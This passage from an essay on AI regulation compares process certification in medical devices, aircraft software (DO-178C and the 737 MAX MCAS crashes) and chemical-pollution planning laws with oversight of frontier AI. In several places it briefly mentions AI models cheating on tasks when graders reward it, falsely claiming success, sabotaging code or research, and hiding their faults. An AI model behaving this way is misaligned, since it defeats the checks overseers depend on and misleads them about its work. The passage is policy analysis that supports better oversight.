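The law was one obstacle, but the FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for new and higher-risk products. It could not yet identify even a class of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It suggested that appraisals might in the future reduce the number of product reviews and let the remaining ones focus on what an appraisal can't reveal.

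The pilot is weak evidence about whether approving developers leads to safe products, because it included few products and did not compare the harm done under the two systems. It is more informative about how to examine a company. FDA staff learned more from figures showing how well a process worked than from the written procedures alone. They collected 250 such indicators and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security, and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws an update and restores the earlier version. Many of these indicators measure what happened to the product, so the most useful evidence about the process was partly evidence about its results.

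Staff also saw that companies differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their documented procedures. Others could also show that they monitored indicators of safety, and the most mature could point to occasions when an indicator had led them to change a product. An AI supervisor could ask for similar examples, such as a warning during training that led the company to change its plans. Anthropic's discovery of the login screens that rewarded guessing would be a fair example.

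The form of the report also mattered. In an early test on past applications, FDA reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company had passed or a full account of the appraisal. A summary in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The first appraisals also had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The AI companies now admitting embedded evaluators are at a similar stage, with each evaluator working under its own terms.

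### Aircraft software and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on process for the most dangerous software because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, testing cannot show that such software is reliable enough. Engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

The usual standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The worst possible effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

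| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the decision it belongs to |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

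The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. This tracing exposes code that serves no requirement, a check that no AI company could run on a neural network's weights.

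The standard's strictest testing rule, which applies at Level A, keeps testing manageable by not requiring every combination of conditions. Suppose a program deploys a brake if A is true and either B or C is true. The three conditions have eight possible combinations. The rule requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes only four well-chosen combinations. With 20 such conditions, testing every combination would take about a million tests, but the rule can be met with as few as 21.

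DO-178C requires a lot of testing, but the tests mostly check the program against its requirements. The standard does not convert a software level into a failure rate, so a developer that meets all 71 objectives has still not shown that its software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Even so, before 2018 airliners had flown for decades with software in critical systems, and investigators had not blamed a fatal crash on code that failed to meet its requirements. In 2011 the computer scientist John Rushby observed that certification seemed to work but that nobody really knew why. The standard doesn't set out the reasoning that connects its objectives to safety, so Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, later had to reconstruct it.

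The objectives may have removed nearly all the serious faults. The software may also owe its record to experienced companies that change their designs slowly, or to backup systems and pilots that cope with faults. If the objectives are responsible, a new company can follow them and expect similar results, but if experience is responsible, the same paperwork from a new company would be much weaker evidence of safety. An AI standard modelled on DO-178C would face this problem from the start, because no company has decades of experience with frontier models. The National Research Council committee would have wanted direct evidence whichever explanation was correct.

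Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated it was pointing dangerously high. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. No coding standard could have fixed this weakness, because the software was doing what its requirements specified.

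The mistakes came earlier, in the safety assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a familiar procedure. Indonesian investigators found that this rating meant Boeing did not have to analyse the possible causes of such an activation more rigorously. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off several alarms, which made the problem much harder to diagnose.

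Boeing had evidence against its assumption. A congressional investigation found that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, increasing the maximum distance it could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not fully update the safety documents it gave the regulator. The investigators stressed that the aircraft had still complied with the regulations.

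A higher software level would probably not have prevented the crashes by itself, because engineers would only have checked more thoroughly that MCAS met requirements that were wrong. Direct evaluation could have helped if it had included the faulty sensor and ordinary pilots. But Boeing did test its pilots, and those tests shared the safety assessment's mistaken assumptions, so both missed the same danger.

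AI companies also use an early judgement of risk to decide how much scrutiny a model gets. If a company wrongly assumes, for example, that users will notice sabotaged code, it may choose tests and safeguards that are too weak. A complete record of those tests would not reveal the mistake. A supervisor would also have to ask for the company's assumptions and any evidence it had against them.

Aviation recovered from this failure in a way that would be hard to copy. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a problem. Investigators in several countries published what had gone wrong. But even in aviation, the response to the first crash was slow. In December 2018, a US regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet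 the aircraft kept flying until the second crash three months later.

### Rules that make firms plan

The management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour for AI requires each firm to work out its own safety process. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when this makes sense. A regulator can intervene when a firm plans, by requiring planning; when it acts, by prescribing a technology; or when its activities affect the public, by limiting the harm. The best choice depends on how easily the regulator can measure the harm and how similar the firms are.

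| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is easy to measure | Prescribe a technology or limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Harm is hard to measure | Prescribe a technology | Require firms to plan |

Meat processing is one example. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which did little to detect bacteria. Since 1996, processors have had to identify the hazards at every stage, find the points where they can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stay within it. A plant might set a minimum cooking temperature and log the temperature of every batch. Inspectors can read the log and also take samples of the meat.

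Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show what rules that require planning can achieve. A firm doesn't know what a plan will reveal until it has paid for the planning. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million and a 90% chance of finding nothing useful. Planning is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so if it costs $150,000, the firm won't do it voluntarily. A fine of more than $50,000 for failing to plan would make planning worthwhile, and if the firm found the improvement, it would make the change without further pressure.

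The improvement may instead cost the firm money and mainly benefit other people. The firm will then carry out its plan only if the expected penalty for not doing so is larger than the loss. Fining firms only for failing to plan would lead them to write good plans but do little to carry them out.

AI companies would profit from some safety measures but not others. Searching training environments for faulty graders may well be profitable, since a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. Delaying a release by six months because of an ambiguous warning probably would not be. A law that only required companies to make plans would be much more likely to get them to do the search than to accept the delay.

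The best measurements of how well such rules work come from the regulation of toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of these chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in those states with factories in other states. Factories subject to the rules reduced their releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put Bennear's estimate of the reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds more than at comparable factories. The data covered just over 31,000 factories, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the research. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*,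 which followed nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years, estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced annual releases by 11% to 15%.

These figures rely on factories' own reports. If a factory has to report a chemical only when it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year, cutting its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 reduces its reported releases to zero, although little has changed. Stavins and Miller's project found that such thresholds might account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law. Rankings that sorted factories into four groups by their releases could be wrong 45% of the time. This makes the size of the effect less certain, but it does not overturn Bennear's result, which compares factories across states.

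Other programmes did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those facilities reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no significant difference in other respects. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme and reported large improvements, but many of these had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

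They also raise the possibility that managers' attitudes account for most of the improvement, in which case forcing a formal system on a reluctant firm would achieve little. Bennear's study is reassuring on this point because the states made planning compulsory and the factories still reduced their releases.

A rule can reduce harm across an industry without making compliance good evidence about any one firm. Even if planning laws lowered emissions by 15%, a regulator would learn very little about a particular factory's emissions from the fact that it had a plan. Supporters of process rules for AI can cite Bennear's result as a reason to make companies plan, but not as a reason to skip testing a model whose developer has planned well.

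Coglianese and Crum describe AI as varied, fast-changing and hard to monitor, which puts it in the bottom right of the table. They cite the evidence from toxic chemicals and a fall in foodborne illness after the food safety rules, but warn that good results are never guaranteed. Regulators would have to decide which systems need such rules, what firms must do, and how closely people must supervise the systems. Coglianese and Crum want stricter requirements for general-purpose models and for systems with a poor record, which could include regular reviews and government approval of the firm's plan. They would also allow fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves.

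### What AI has in common with the successes

Certifying a process has been most informative where the technology was stable, people knew how the required steps affected the outcome, and they found failures often enough to correct mistakes.

Aircraft software meets the stability condition fairly well. The version before DO-178C lasted 19 years, and an airliner design can stay in service even longer. Frontier AI does not meet the condition, because companies change their methods with every model. Coglianese and Lazer's approach avoids this problem by letting each firm revise its own steps, but a process that keeps changing never builds up the track record needed to justify trusting it without a test.

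AI developers understand how steps affect outcomes better in some parts of development than in others. A meat processor knows from experiment how much heat kills a given bacterium. AI developers know that a grader that rewards cheating tends to produce a model that cheats, and they can look for such graders. They don't know which graders will also produce a model that sabotages research, or how much repair work a model can undergo before it starts to hide its faults. Aviation's experience suggests that a process can be useful before anyone fully understands why it works, but confidence in aviation's processes came from a long record of safe flights.

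Feedback is the condition that supervisors could improve most. AI companies see minor failures every day, including faulty code, false claims of success and cheating on tasks, so they can find out fairly quickly whether a change in training reduced them. Outsiders see far fewer of these failures. Coglianese and Crum suggest a compulsory central system for reporting incidents, and mention the US aviation regulator's anonymous channel for reports of dangerous behaviour by pilots. A similar system for AI could show whether companies with better procedures have fewer ordinary failures, but it would contain hardly any catastrophes and no sabotage that had gone unnoticed.
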